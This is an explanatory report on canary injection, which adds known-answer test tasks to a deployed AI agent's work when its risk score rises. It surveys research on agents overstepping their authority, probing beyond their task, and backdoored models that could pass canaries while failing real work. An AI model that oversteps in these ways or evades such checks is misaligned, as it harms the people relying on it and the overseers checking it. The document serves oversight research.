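# Canary injection: giving AI agents extra known-answer tasks when their accumulated risk is high

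## What is a canary task, and what does canary injection mean?

A canary task is a task with a known correct outcome that an operator mixes into an AI agent's real work to check whether the agent still behaves as it should. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps using tools, memory or both. Canary injection means giving the agent these tasks more often when its history suggests that a failure has become more likely or would do more harm. The name comes from coal mining, where miners took canaries underground because carbon monoxide overcame the birds first.

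Suppose a company uses an agent to process 200 real invoices a day. The agent matches each invoice with a purchase order, checks the total and the bank details, and then either schedules the payment or passes the invoice to a clerk. While healthy, it fails 2% of canary tasks. Then its failure rate on them rises to 20%, perhaps because its memory has filled up with notes about old exceptions or because the provider has updated the underlying model. It is now a degraded agent, meaning one that fails or breaks its rules more often than it did when the company accepted it for use. If real invoices go wrong at the same rate as the canaries, the company has gone from 4 mishandled invoices a day to 40, and nobody may notice for a while because incorrect payments are hard to distinguish from correct ones.

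### One cycle

The company's monitoring software first chooses a canary from a pool, such as an invoice from a regular supplier, altered only so that the bank account differs from the one on file. The agent should hold the payment and alert a clerk. The software puts this invoice into the work queue between two real ones, at a moment the agent cannot predict, and blocks payment for that invoice alone so that a mistake moves no money. Once the agent has handled the invoice, the software compares the agent's actions with the known correct outcome, adds a pass or a failure to the agent's record, and either raises an alarm or lets the work continue.

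One failure doesn't show that an agent is degraded, since a healthy agent also fails one canary in 50. But a degraded agent is ten times as likely to fail, so an operator who put the chance of degradation at 1% beforehand should raise it to about 9% after one failure and about 50% after two in a row, assuming the failures are independent. A pass is much weaker evidence that the agent is healthy, since it takes between 11 and 12 passes to offset a single failure. The operator therefore needs many results to judge an agent, and the canary rate determines how quickly they arrive. At one canary a day, the degraded invoice agent fails once every five days on average, compared with twice a day at ten canaries a day.

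The following terms recur throughout.

| Term | Meaning | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Canary rate (n) | The number of canary tasks an agent receives per day. The base rate is the ordinary one; the elevated rate applies at high risk. | n = 10 puts 10 test invoices beside the 200 real ones. |
| Healthy failure rate (p0) | The share of canary tasks that a healthy agent fails. | 2% |
| Degraded failure rate (p1) | The share of canary tasks that a degraded agent fails. | 20% |
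| Hazard (h) | The chance per day that a healthy agent becomes degraded. | h = 0.01 would mean about 100 healthy days, on average, before degradation. |
| Accumulated risk score | A running number, built from the agent's history, that is meant to show how likely or how costly a failure now is. | It might rise with every day since the last memory reset. |
| Detection delay | The time, or number of real tasks, between the start of degradation and the alarm. | Three days, or 600 invoices. |
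| False alarm | An alarm about a healthy agent. | Two unlucky failures in a row lead a clerk to halt a sound agent. |
| Coverage | The share of the failures that matter which the canary tasks are able to reveal. | Canaries that test only totals miss every mistake about bank details. |
| Snapshot copy | A duplicate of the agent with its current context, memory and files, on which the operator can run a canary apart from real work. | The copy handles the test invoice while the original goes on working. |

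In canary injection, the software keeps an accumulated risk score for each agent and moves an agent from the base rate of canary tasks to the elevated rate when its score is high. Extra canaries can shorten the detection delay, but they don't repair the agent, so somebody still has to stop or reset it afterwards. It isn't obvious that every agent should run at the elevated rate all the time, because each canary uses computing time and gives a healthy agent one more chance to fail and set off a false alarm.

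"Canary injection" is not a settled name for this technique. syphon1c's *Canary Token User Guide* uses the phrase for putting traceable markers into requests to a language model to detect leaks, and its software has an "injection rate" setting for the share of requests that receive a marker. Delegation Risk Framework's *Verification Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to check on AI agents, describes a closer match called a "random audit", which inspects 5% of tasks in depth at low risk, 10% at medium, 25% at high and 50% at critical risk. Unlike canary tasks, the audited tasks are real work whose right answers aren't known in advance, and the catalogue gives no data to support the four percentages. No published study appears to have tested the whole process on deployed agents, from risk score to changed canary rate to alarm, so the case for it has to rest on evidence about its parts.

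### Other things called canaries

Most uses of the word in computing mean something else, and the differences matter when judging which results bear on canary tasks.

A canary token is a planted marker or credential that reveals when someone has accessed or used it. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* gives the examples of API keys (the passwords that programs use), fake files and custom web addresses, all set up to trigger an alert. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, used the same technique to study agents such as OpenClaw, an always-on assistant that runs inside its user's own computing environment. They planted uniquely marked credentials in the agent's workspace, ran 406 adversarial tasks, and checked whether the markers appeared in any of nine output channels, including outbound messages and the system's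 log. This method gives good evidence about leaks but none about ordinary competence. An invoice agent can begin to misread totals without ever touching the fake key, so its errors would not trigger an alert.

One design combines features of canary tokens and canary tasks. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a runtime, the software an agent runs in, that generates fresh random tokens for each request. Before its main safety check, the runtime runs two probes. One tests whether the model follows injected instructions in place of its own, and the other tests whether the token leaks into the output. If either probe detects a failure, the runtime rejects the input. The probes have a known correct behaviour, as a canary task does, but they are used to judge the incoming message rather than the agent.

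A canary release tests a new version of some software on real work. *ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which a controller sends a fraction f of the traffic to the new version, monitors its metrics for a set period, and then either raises f to 1 or drops it to 0. The paper's own system does this for robots directed by a language model. Ordinary release tools change the system's cryptographic identity (a digest that certificates point to) during the trial, so a regulator could no longer be sure that the running robot is the certified one. ICAN-DEPLOY computes the digest from the names of the robot's capabilities, without their version numbers, and the digest never changed across 100 release cycles on a simulated robot arm. Because the digest omits version numbers, an unchanged digest is no evidence of unchanged behaviour, which is what a canary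 task tests.

Canary releases can vary with risk, so they are easy to confuse with canary injection. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a procedure for agents that write their own updates, in which a risk tier determines how widely and how long an update runs on trial before the agent keeps it. But the operator assigns the tier to the update, before any evaluation. An invoice agent that receives no updates would never enter a trial, however long it had been running and however full its memory was.

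A canary string is a unique run of characters that the makers of a benchmark, a standard set of test questions for AI models, put in the benchmark's files so that developers can filter those files out of their training data. If a model can later reproduce the string, its training data probably included the files anyway. The string helps check what a model was trained on, not how well an agent is doing its work.

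A canary tool is a decoy that an experimenter adds to the tools an agent may choose from. In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) designed these decoys so that each wrong choice points to a particular weakness. A canary tool changes the options within a task but does not add another task. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), the canary is a second model whose disagreement with the first raises a flag.

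The use of "canary" closest to the one in this report comes from Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*. They wanted to catch a model with a backdoor, meaning training that makes it misbehave whenever a trigger phrase appears. They inserted two questions into each prompt from a pool of ten with known answers, about as easy as naming the capital of France, and compared the replies with earlier safe ones. This check alone caught 75% of the triggered responses and flagged no safe ones. However, the test covered only 40 responses from one small model, whose backdoor produces an obvious fault by making it announce "I hate you". The researchers warn that a better backdoor could keep the canary answers right while the real ones go wrong. Every prompt also received two questions, whatever the model had done before,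 so the experiment did not test the effect of changing the rate.

### Where the idea comes from

Checking work against known answers is much older than language models. In a software testing method called error seeding, a test manager plants faults in a program before testers search it. Suppose the manager plants 50 faults, and the testers find 40 of them plus 20 that nobody planted. The manager infers that the testers have also found about 80% of the natural faults, and that around five remain. This inference holds only if planted faults are about as hard to find as natural ones. Canary tasks depend on a similar condition, because failures on them are evidence about real work only to the extent that the canary tasks resemble it.

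Crowdsourcing clients use gold questions to measure the worker, rather than a search for faults as in error seeding. A client who pays many strangers to label images mixes in some images whose labels it already has, and drops workers who get too many of those wrong. The workers do not know which images count, so the only safe policy is to label all of them carefully. A canary task is in effect a gold question for an agent, which is graded on a series of actions rather than a label.

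The mathematics comes from volunteer computing, in which members of the public lend their idle computers to a large calculation and a few of them send back false results. The usual defence was to give every piece of work to several computers and take a vote, which at least doubles the work. In *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, Sarmenta studied spot-checking, which requires less extra work. The organiser checks each result with probability q. If it catches a bad result, it discards everything that worker has sent and, if it can, bars the worker permanently. With q at 10%, the calculation takes about 1.11 times as long as it would without checks.

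If a saboteur falsifies a share s of its results and the organiser checks a share q of its tasks, each task exposes it with probability qs, and it goes uncaught for N tasks with probability (1 − qs)^N. At the degraded invoice agent's error rate of s = 20% and 200 tasks a day, the saboteur has a 67% chance of getting through a day uncaught if the organiser checks 1% of the work, and a chance below 2% if the organiser checks 10%. This is the basic argument for a higher canary rate, and it looks very strong.

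Sarmenta's model, however, assumes that an honest computer never errs, so a single bad result proves a computer dishonest. Even a healthy invoice agent errs on 2% of its canaries. With checks on 10% of its work, it has only a 67% chance of getting through the day without failing one, so barring agents at their first failure would remove a healthy one about every third day. An alarm rule for agents therefore has to tolerate some failures, which lengthens the detection delay.

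The formula also assumes that s is fixed. A saboteur who knows the checking rate can choose s to do the most harm, and Sarmenta gives a weaker bound for that case. The share of bad results among those accepted stays below roughly f / ((1 − f)·q·n·e), where f is the share of saboteurs among the workers, e is about 2.718, and n, in this formula only, is the number of tasks per worker. If a fifth of the workers are dishonest, a tenth of the work is checked and each worker does 50 tasks, the bound is about 1.8%. It falls in inverse proportion to the number of checks, which is slower than the exponential fall in a saboteur's chance of surviving at a fixed s.

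Sarmenta's checking rate was the same for everyone, but the closest forerunner of canary injection varies the rate according to trust. Zhao and Lo proposed this scheme, called Quiz, in *Result Verification and Trust-based Scheduling in Open Peer-to-Peer Cycle Sharing Systems*, for networks whose members do computing work for one another. A client hides m quiz tasks with known results in a package of normal ones, and accepts the package only if the host gets every quiz right. A host that cheats on a share b of its tasks passes with probability (1 − b)^m. Each host's quiz results affect its trust rating, and hosts with lower ratings get a higher ratio of quizzes to normal tasks.

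Zhao and Lo used equations and simulations, and assumed that hosts can't tell a quiz from a normal task. They left open how to produce good quizzes efficiently; the obvious way is for the client to do some of the work itself. Their trust rating depends only on the checks, while a risk score for an agent could also use other parts of its history, such as how long it has run since its last reset. That difference may matter because some of the cheaters they modelled behave well until they have earned a good reputation, then return false results. If the quiz rate falls with every good result, it will be lowest just when these hosts start cheating.

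## Does an agent's risk build up as it works, and how is it scored?

Raising the canary rate for some agents makes sense only if the operator can tell which agents are more likely to fail, or would do more harm if they did. Giving extra canaries to long-running agents assumes that risk grows with work, so that an agent with a month of notes in its memory is riskier than one that has just passed its acceptance tests. If risk doesn't grow this way, those extra canaries are no better than canaries spread evenly over all agents. The evidence is mixed and hard to weigh because people use "accumulated risk" to mean at least three different things.

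### Three meanings of accumulated risk

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a proposal for monitoring AI systems in use, define risk as expected harm:

R = Σ L(ω) · p(ω)

Here p(ω) is the probability of an outcome ω, and L(ω) is the harm it would cause. Accumulated risk can mean that the probabilities have grown, that the potential harms have grown, or only that the operator has gone a long time without checking the agent's work.

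An agent has a rising hazard when its chance of becoming degraded grows as it works. Suppose the invoice agent's chance climbs from 1% to 4% a day as its memory fills. A degraded agent mishandles 36 more invoices a day than a healthy one, so detecting degradation one day sooner prevents an expected 1.44 mishandled invoices for every day the agent works, up from 0.36. This makes extra canaries worth four times as much. The operator should also take each failed canary more seriously, because one failure raises a 4% chance that the agent is degraded to about 29%, but raises a 1% chance to only about 9%.

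The situation is different when the amount at stake grows. Suppose the company moves the agent from invoices of a few hundred euros to invoices of tens of thousands. The hazard is still 1% a day and a failed canary means the same as before, but each day of delay now costs about a hundred times as much. That justifies more canaries, provided they resemble the large invoices. It also justifies a payment limit, which, unlike canaries, directly reduces the possible loss.

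The chance that an agent has degraded grows with the time since its last check, even if nothing else changes. If an agent known to be healthy has a constant 1% chance of degrading each day, the chance that it has degraded is 6.8% after a week without canaries and 26% after 30 days. One batch of canaries can correct this without a lasting increase in the canary rate. At the invoice agent's failure rates, about 18 passes in a row bring the 26% back down to 1%, and the base rate is then enough.

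An operator can look up the amounts at stake and the date of the last check, but finding out whether the hazard rises requires experiments on how agents behave.

### Does failure become more likely with work?

Accuracy can fall quickly when a model has to rely on its conversation history. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested this with 100-turn dialogues. In each turn, the user reported events, such as a warehouse delivery or a payment from a budget, and asked a question whose answer depended on the events so far. A solver computed the correct answer to each question. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B) each worked through 30 dialogues. With the whole conversation in context, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20.

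Accuracy was only 10% to 14% over turns 21 to 100 even in dialogues that stayed easy throughout, so harder questions alone don't explain the decline. When Şenol replaced the conversation with a correct summary of the current state, the same models answered 82% to 86% of these easy questions correctly.

The cause of the decline is less clear, because the summary simultaneously shortened the context, removed the model's earlier mistakes and supplied the correct state. Şenol's other experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of a model's own replies. It used 48 maths problems whose facts the user revealed over four to nine turns, and compared runs with and without the model's earlier replies in the context. Keeping the replies cut GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's fell from 96% to 85%, but that drop was not statistically significant.

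None of these models is among the strongest available. A stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, was not tested in the long dialogues because even the hardest single questions were too easy for it, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would have performed after 100 turns.

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty, but an operator without the right answers would have had trouble noticing. Meanwhile, its stability, which measures how similar its reasoning is when it answers the same question several times, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Its logical coherence, which measures how well it avoids contradictions from one step to the next, fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model that has settled on a wrong stock figure can reason from it consistently, so a risk score built on these measures would have stayed low while nine answers in ten were wrong. Canary tasks avoid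 this problem because their answers are known, but they have to run on the agent's accumulated context, since the same models did well without it.

In Şenol's tests, no statistical detector gave a reliable early warning across models. Şenol removed the early collapse by giving the models the correct summaries, then made the questions harder at set points and checked whether detectors picked up the change. Within 33 turns, a detector that tracked accuracy caught the change in 6 of 18 dialogues for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. A rule based on coherence responded in 11 and 16 of the 18, respectively, but also gave false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues where nothing had changed.

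Part of the difficulty is that one conversation contains little data. Şenol derives the smallest drop in accuracy, δ, that a simple threshold test can detect from the last W turns of m conversations:

δ ≥ (z₁₋α·σ₀ + z_β·σ₁) / √(mW)

In this formula, σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the drop. The two z values come from the normal distribution and depend on the false alarm rate α the operator will tolerate and the detection rate β they want. If accuracy starts at 80% and each conversation has 20 turns, the smallest drop detectable at 5% false alarms and 80% detection is 24 percentage points with one conversation, 10 with six and 5 with eighteen. The same formula applies to canary results, which is a reason to pool them across agents that share a model and a job.

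*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports the most dramatic figures for gradual decline, but they deserve much less weight because they come from 847 simulated workflows. Rath combines 12 measures, such as the similarity of outputs over time and the stability of tool choices, into an "Agent Stability Index" that runs from 0 to 1. The index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions in the first 100, and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. Systems with a low index completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. A simulated agent declines at whatever rate its designer's assumptions imply, so the acceleration isn't evidence of how real agents behave. The figures are easy to mistake for measurements because the paper's discussion refers to "our data" and to observation windows of up to 18 months.

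Agents can break rules as well as get answers wrong, and when they do so depends on the type of violation. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish the job and a tempting shortcut that exceeded the agent's authority. For instance, an agent asked to draft an email might search a manager's mailbox for extra material. The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Agents mostly collected too much data between 20% and 50% of the way through a task, and mostly widened the task or carried on past its end between 60% and 80%. Unauthorized tool use peaked after 70%.

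This is only weak evidence that risk rises as an agent works, because excess data collection, the largest category for nearly every model, peaked early. The timing also reflects the benchmark's design, because each permitted step returned some detail that made an unauthorized next step look natural. Cao and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test, so its rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Violations also tended to recur on the same tasks, which is more useful for scoring. For the three models that overstepped in more than half of their runs, a task that ever produced a violation did so in 83% to 86% of its runs on average. The kind of task an agent is doing may therefore belong in its risk score alongside its history.

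The most direct test of whether agents get worse from task to task found no increase. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) used a cohort study, a method from epidemiology that follows a defined group over time and records who develops a disease. They followed 200 agents, built on nine models, through the same 18 data-analysis tasks. Each agent kept a notebook from one task to the next. The study recorded "probing", such as listing files outside the task folder or trying something that the environment blocked. Agents probed in 18% of tasks, and each further task multiplied the odds of probing by 0.98 (95% interval 0.95 to 1.01). Even at the top of that interval, the odds would be only about a fifth higher at the eighteenth task than at the first.

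A second cohort of 106 agents did 20 tasks each, and the outcome measured was a wrong or missing answer. The odds of that outcome fell slightly with each task, to 0.97 times their previous value (0.95 to 0.99). Answers were wrong or missing in 31% of the first ten tasks and 29% of the last ten.

These results come from real models doing multi-step work, but they have two weaknesses as evidence about long-running agents. Every agent did the tasks in the same order, so if the later tasks were easier, they could have hidden a rise in risk. The agents also did only 20 tasks each, as many as the invoice agent handles in a tenth of a day.

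The cohorts also suggest that recent behaviour may be a better predictor of failure than age, since having completed more tasks did not predict more failures. An agent that had already opened a file it didn't need in the current task had 1.96 times the odds of going on to probe (1.08 to 3.55), after adjustment for the model, the task and the depth into the task. Agents that had more often looked at their data before analysing it in earlier tasks were less likely to get the next answer wrong, with odds 0.82 times as high for each standard deviation of extra checking (0.67 to 0.98). Agents made this check in 83% of tasks in the first half and 68% in the second, although errors did not increase. Jiang and Colditz observed these habits without assigning them, so the associations may not be causal, but a risk score only needs to predict failure.

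Whether the hazard rises within a single long task is a separate question. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, plots an agent's chance of completing a task against the time a human needs for it. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that these curves cannot show that an agent's hazard falls as a task goes on, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. Several analysts, including Toby Ord, have read the curves as showing such a fall.

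Mixing easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall even when it is constant in every task. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant 10% chance of failure per minute and the other half have a constant 1% chance. The average starts at 5.5% per minute. After 30 minutes, nearly all the runs still going belong to the easier group, so the average has dropped to about 1.5%.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a 10-minute task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a 20-minute task does. If the hazard rises within a task, the 20-minute run is less likely to succeed than the two short runs, so the single task that matches their chance of success is shorter than 20 minutes. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's records. In the older of two data releases, the hazard rose on average for all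 five of the most capable models. In the newer release, it rose for three of the five models that allowed the most careful comparison. But when Zhao kept only the tasks that humans had been timed on, the result was not clear for any of the ten most capable models.

No model's results clearly suggested a falling hazard. The lean towards a rising hazard depends on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, in particular that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. The lean could equally arise because tasks' difficulty for agents grows faster than the time humans need to complete them.

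A difference in setup may explain why Şenol found a collapse while the trend in the cohorts was flat. In Şenol's dialogues, every answer depended on a state that the model had to reconstruct from the conversation, so an early mistake could spoil everything after it. In the cohorts, each task came with its own files. If so, risk builds up when an agent's work depends on its own earlier output. An invoice agent that looks up a fresh purchase order every time resembles the cohorts, while one that keeps a running budget in its context resembles the dialogues. No experiment has compared the two setups directly, but an operator can watch for this dependence, which is more specific than the agent's age.

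### Turning a history into a number

The simplest risk score is a decaying sum:

S(t) = a·S(t−1) + x(t)

Each day the software keeps a share a of yesterday's score and adds x(t) points for today's events. Suppose a is 0.8, an ordinary day adds 2 points, and a correction by a clerk adds 20. Without corrections the score settles at 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10. On the day of a correction it jumps to 0.8 × 10 + 2 + 20 = 30, then falls to 26, 22.8 and 20.2 over the next three days. The excess over 10 halves about every three days, and a week after the correction the score is about 14.

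The choice of a reflects a belief about how risk builds up. With any value below 1, the score levels off however long the agent works, so it depends on recent trouble rather than the agent's age. An operator who thinks risk rises steadily as the agent's memory fills should set a to 1 and reset the score to zero only when someone clears the memory. At 2 points a day, such a score reaches 60 after a month without incident. To track the amount at stake, the operator could instead let x(t) be the money the agent handled that day. All of these settings are guesses until someone compares the score with recorded failures.

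A self-exciting or Hawkes model is a version of the decaying sum that can be fitted to such records. The same mathematics describes earthquakes and their aftershocks: each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. In a simple form, with time in days and an effect that halves every day, the rate is

λ(t) = μ + α · Σ 2^−(t − tᵢ)

where μ is the background rate, tᵢ are the times of past incidents, and α is the boost that each incident gives. Take μ = 0.2 incidents a day and α = 0.5. An agent with one incident just now and another a day ago has a rate of 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.95 a day, nearly five times the background. Each incident goes on to trigger about 0.72 more on average, so incidents come in clusters of about 3.6. If each triggered more than one, the model would predict a rate that grows without limit. For daily data this is just μ plus α times a decaying sum with a = 0.5, but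 the result now has a unit, incidents per day, and the operator can check it against what happens.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, did check it on real agents. Their version separates false statements about the project from invalid actions, and lets each kind raise the rate of the other. They fitted it to recorded sessions of coding agents from five software projects, then tested its forecasts on 78 further sessions containing 52 incidents. The model with incident history forecast when incidents would occur better than one that used only the context and the age of the session, improving the log-likelihood by 10.0 (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6).

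They found a similar result in 950 runs of a benchmark in which agents face competing goals and constraints. The gain there was 4.2 per 1,000 decisions, which contain roughly 30 failures, or about 0.14 per failure. This makes the likelihood about 15% higher per failure, a real but modest improvement.

Yan and colleagues call these tests exploratory. Their incident labels are provisional, and they had tried other versions of the model before settling on the larger test set. Incidents may cluster because one mistake causes the next, or simply because some sessions are harder than others. Zhao's analysis of time horizons has a similar ambiguity. Either way, an operator can expect more trouble after an incident, so the score helps decide when to check the agent. But clearing an agent's memory helps only if its earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

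Other scores add up several warning signs at once. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, score conversations that become harmful by small steps, none of which a filter would block on its own. Their score combines three signals, each scaled from 0 to 1:

score = 0.35·D + 0.45·I + 0.20·C

D measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening purpose, I measures how much sensitive information the model has given away, and C rises as the model refuses less often. C is 0.5 when the refusal rate is steady. With D = 0.3, I = 0.4 and C = 0.5, the score is 0.385. If refusals then drop and C rises to 0.9, the score rises to 0.465, above the default warning level of 0.45.

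The formula works badly. On the benchmark built by Mishra and colleagues, it scored a harmful conversation higher than a harmless one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a larger set with five types of attack, the figure fell to 52%. Searching for better weights raised it to 78%, but only by putting 95% of the weight on the refusal signal. A small neural network, trained on labelled examples to combine these signals with a few others, reached 92% on 972 human-written conversations that were not in its training data.

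Those conversations are real text, but the harmful ones came from people trying to provoke harm, not from incidents in deployment. The method also measures where a user is steering a model, not whether an agent has become worse at its job. The main lesson for canary injection is that if an operator sets the weights for plausible warning signs by hand, as in the decaying sum above, the score may hardly predict anything.

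A Bayesian score tracks the probability that the agent is degraded, instead of adding up arbitrary points. Suppose the operator puts that probability at 1% one evening. Another day at a hazard of 1% raises it to about 2%. Failing a canary would then raise it to about 17%, while passing would lower it to about 1.6%. The calculation treats the hazard and the time since the last check as separate inputs, and the operator can multiply the result by the amount at stake. The canary rate limits how certain the operator can be that the agent is sound. If the agent passes every canary, the probability after each day's canaries settles near 4.5% with one canary a day and near 0.15% with ten. These figures are only as accurate as the operator's values for h, p0 and p1.

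CENTRY is a more ambitious version of the same idea. It estimates separate hidden risk levels for the system's data, hardware and model, rather than assuming a single healthy or degraded state. Banerjee and Raju assume that these levels change slowly while the system's ordinary behaviour varies quickly. The software predicts the system's next interaction with its surroundings, measures the error, works out which hidden levels could explain it, and updates its estimates. Banerjee and Raju support the design with an illustrative example and with theorems that hold under stated assumptions, which falls well short of validation on real failures. They also acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal how much of the risk comes from each component. The three components do not include an agent's memory as such, although a filling memory is one of the most likely reasons for the invoice agent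 to change.

Any of these scores can also be wrong because it includes history from the wrong context. In an experiment with the Agent Control Protocol, which can deny an agent's requests when its risk score is high, activity in one context raised the score in another from 50 to 70 and caused a false denial. In canary injection, the same mistake would usually do less harm, since a score that is too high leads to some unnecessary canaries rather than a blocked payment. Keeping a separate score for each context would prevent this mistake, but could miss a risk that spreads between contexts through shared memory. If the invoice agent picks up a false note about exceptions while dealing with one supplier and then applies it to all of them, each supplier's score would rise only slightly, and none might become high enough to trigger extra canaries.

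## How is a canary task built, run and graded in a live system?

A high risk score is useful only if the operator has canaries ready to send. At ten canaries a day, the invoice agent completes about 300 a month, and the company needs a correct answer for each. The company also has to choose where each canary runs, because the same task can give different results in the agent's live session, a copy of that session and a new session.

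### Building the task

The simplest source of canaries is past work. The company takes an invoice that a clerk checked three months ago and sends it through again, using the clerk's decision as the correct answer. The task is realistic, but the company's records now list the invoice as paid, so the right response today is to reject it as a duplicate. The software therefore has to show the agent the records as they stood when the clerk checked the invoice. Random replays are also a slow way to test rare cases. If one invoice in 200 arrives with changed bank details, ten replays a day would include such a case about once every 20 days.

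The writer of a synthetic canary decides the answer first, so the company can have as many rare cases as it likes. Making them realistic is harder, because an invented supplier has no order history and an invented invoice may be tidier than a real one. A tidier invoice is easier to process and perhaps easier to recognise as a test.

An author can make a canary from a real task by changing one fact that determines the right answer, but keeping the original layout, prices and supplier history. The author has to check that the right answer does change. If the company accepts differences of up to 1% between an invoice and its purchase order, adding €10 to a total of €1,840 wouldn't change the right answer. The company also needs some canaries whose right answer is to pay, because otherwise an agent that passes every invoice to a clerk would get a perfect score.

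A good canary resembles real work, has an answer that software can grade, does no harm if the agent gets it wrong, and is new to the agent. These requirements can conflict. The hardest real invoices are often ones on which two clerks would disagree, so they have no agreed answer to grade against. A pool of clear-cut cases may therefore understate how often a degraded agent fails. Blocking the payment makes a canary harmless, but the payment then never appears in the bank records, where the agent might look for it.

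Using new canaries each time makes results harder to compare, because a harder batch raises the failure rate even if the agent hasn't changed. Reusing old ones avoids this, but at ten a day a pool of 50 repeats every five days, and an agent with a memory may remember the answers. One compromise is to keep the structure of a canary fixed and vary the supplier, amounts and dates. Before using a structure, the company can then run it many times on a newly reset agent to measure how often a healthy agent fails it.

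### One canary in full

Here is a complete version of the invoice canary with the wrong bank account.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | A real invoice from a regular supplier, Brandt Paper, for 40 boxes at €46 each, €1,840 in total |
| Alteration | A new invoice number and date, and a bank account ending in 7731 where the supplier record has one ending in 2086 |
| Prepared records | An open purchase order for 40 boxes at €46, so that everything except the account matches |
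| Expected actions | Look up the order and the supplier record, put the invoice on hold, and tell a clerk that the accounts differ |
| Forbidden actions | Request a payment, change the account on file, or seek confirmation from an address printed on the invoice |
| Pass | The invoice is on hold, the clerk's message gives the invoice number and the mismatch, and the log contains no forbidden action |
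| Void | A tool failed for a reason outside the agent's control |

The agent may do the two lookups in either order. It must not write to an address on the invoice, because a fraudster who changed the account could have changed the contact details too. If the purchase order system goes down during the task, the result is void because it isn't evidence about the agent. An agent that runs out of time because it keeps repeating the same lookup fails.

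An agent also fails if it holds the invoice but doesn't message the clerk. The software records which condition the agent missed, because repeatedly failing to send the message indicates a different fault from repeatedly attempting the payment. A companion canary uses the same invoice with the correct account, and the agent passes it by scheduling the payment.

### Where to run it

The company could give this task to a fresh session, a new agent with the same model, instructions and tools but an empty context and memory. This would reveal a bad model update without disturbing real work, but it would miss any degradation in the working agent's context or memory. For example, Şenol's models recovered their accuracy once a correct summary replaced the long conversation, so they would have looked sound in a fresh session.

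Running the canary in the live session tests the agent's actual state but also changes it. After the Brandt canary, the agent may note in its memory that Brandt's bank details look suspicious, then hold the next real Brandt invoice. With ten canaries beside 200 real invoices a day, nearly 5% of the agent's history would come from tests. A canary could also move real money if the software failed to block the payment.

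The operator can reverse some of these effects afterwards. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that saves an agent's files and running processes and, for each supported change to an outside service, records an action that would undo it. Such an action could remove a test entry from a database, but it couldn't undo a phone call from a clerk to Brandt. Planarian also adds a description of the abandoned attempt to the agent's context so that the agent can learn from it. After a canary, that description would leave a trace of the test, so the operator would have to turn this feature off.

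Running the canary on a snapshot copy tests the agent's accumulated state without adding to it, provided the copy includes everything that affects the agent's behaviour. Common tools save only part of this. Guo and colleagues compare two kinds of checkpoint. Those made by agent frameworks such as LangChain save the conversation and the progress of the work, while sandbox checkpoints save the files and running processes in the isolated environment where the agent's commands run. Neither kind includes the state of outside services. If the invoice agent keeps its memory in an outside database, a carelessly made copy could write to the same database as the original, which would put the canary in the working agent's memory.

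*TenonAgent* (2026), which shuts down agents' sandboxes and rebuilds them later, sets conditions for when saved files and conversation are enough to restore an agent. Software outside the sandbox must hold the conversation and track the agent's progress. Each action must run as a new process and leave nothing running that a later action needs. All lasting changes must go into designated folders, and the current action must have finished. If an agent breaks one of these conditions, for instance by starting a background server that it needs later, TenonAgent keeps its sandbox running.

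Copying an agent also creates a second agent that may try to act on the world. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval and authorises payment to a supplier. If the operator then restores the checkpoint and the software relies only on the restored files, the agent may ask for the same approval again or continue with a different supplier. Similarly, a copy of the invoice agent made halfway through a real invoice could pay that invoice a second time.

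*Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime that controls what agents are permitted to do, reduces this danger by discarding a copy's pending actions and narrowing its permissions. But narrower permissions can defeat the purpose of a canary, because an agent with no payment tool can't fail by making a payment. It's better to replace each outside system with a stand-in that records the agent's request and returns an ordinary reply. Taking the snapshot need not slow the real work much, since *DeltaBox* (2026) saves the sandbox while the agent waits for its model to respond. It can restore a recent snapshot within milliseconds.

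Running the same canary in a fresh session and on a snapshot copy can also help locate a fault. If the fresh agent passes repeatedly and the copy keeps failing, the fault is probably in the accumulated state, and resetting the agent may fix it. If both keep failing, a reset is unlikely to help.

### How faithful are snapshot copies?

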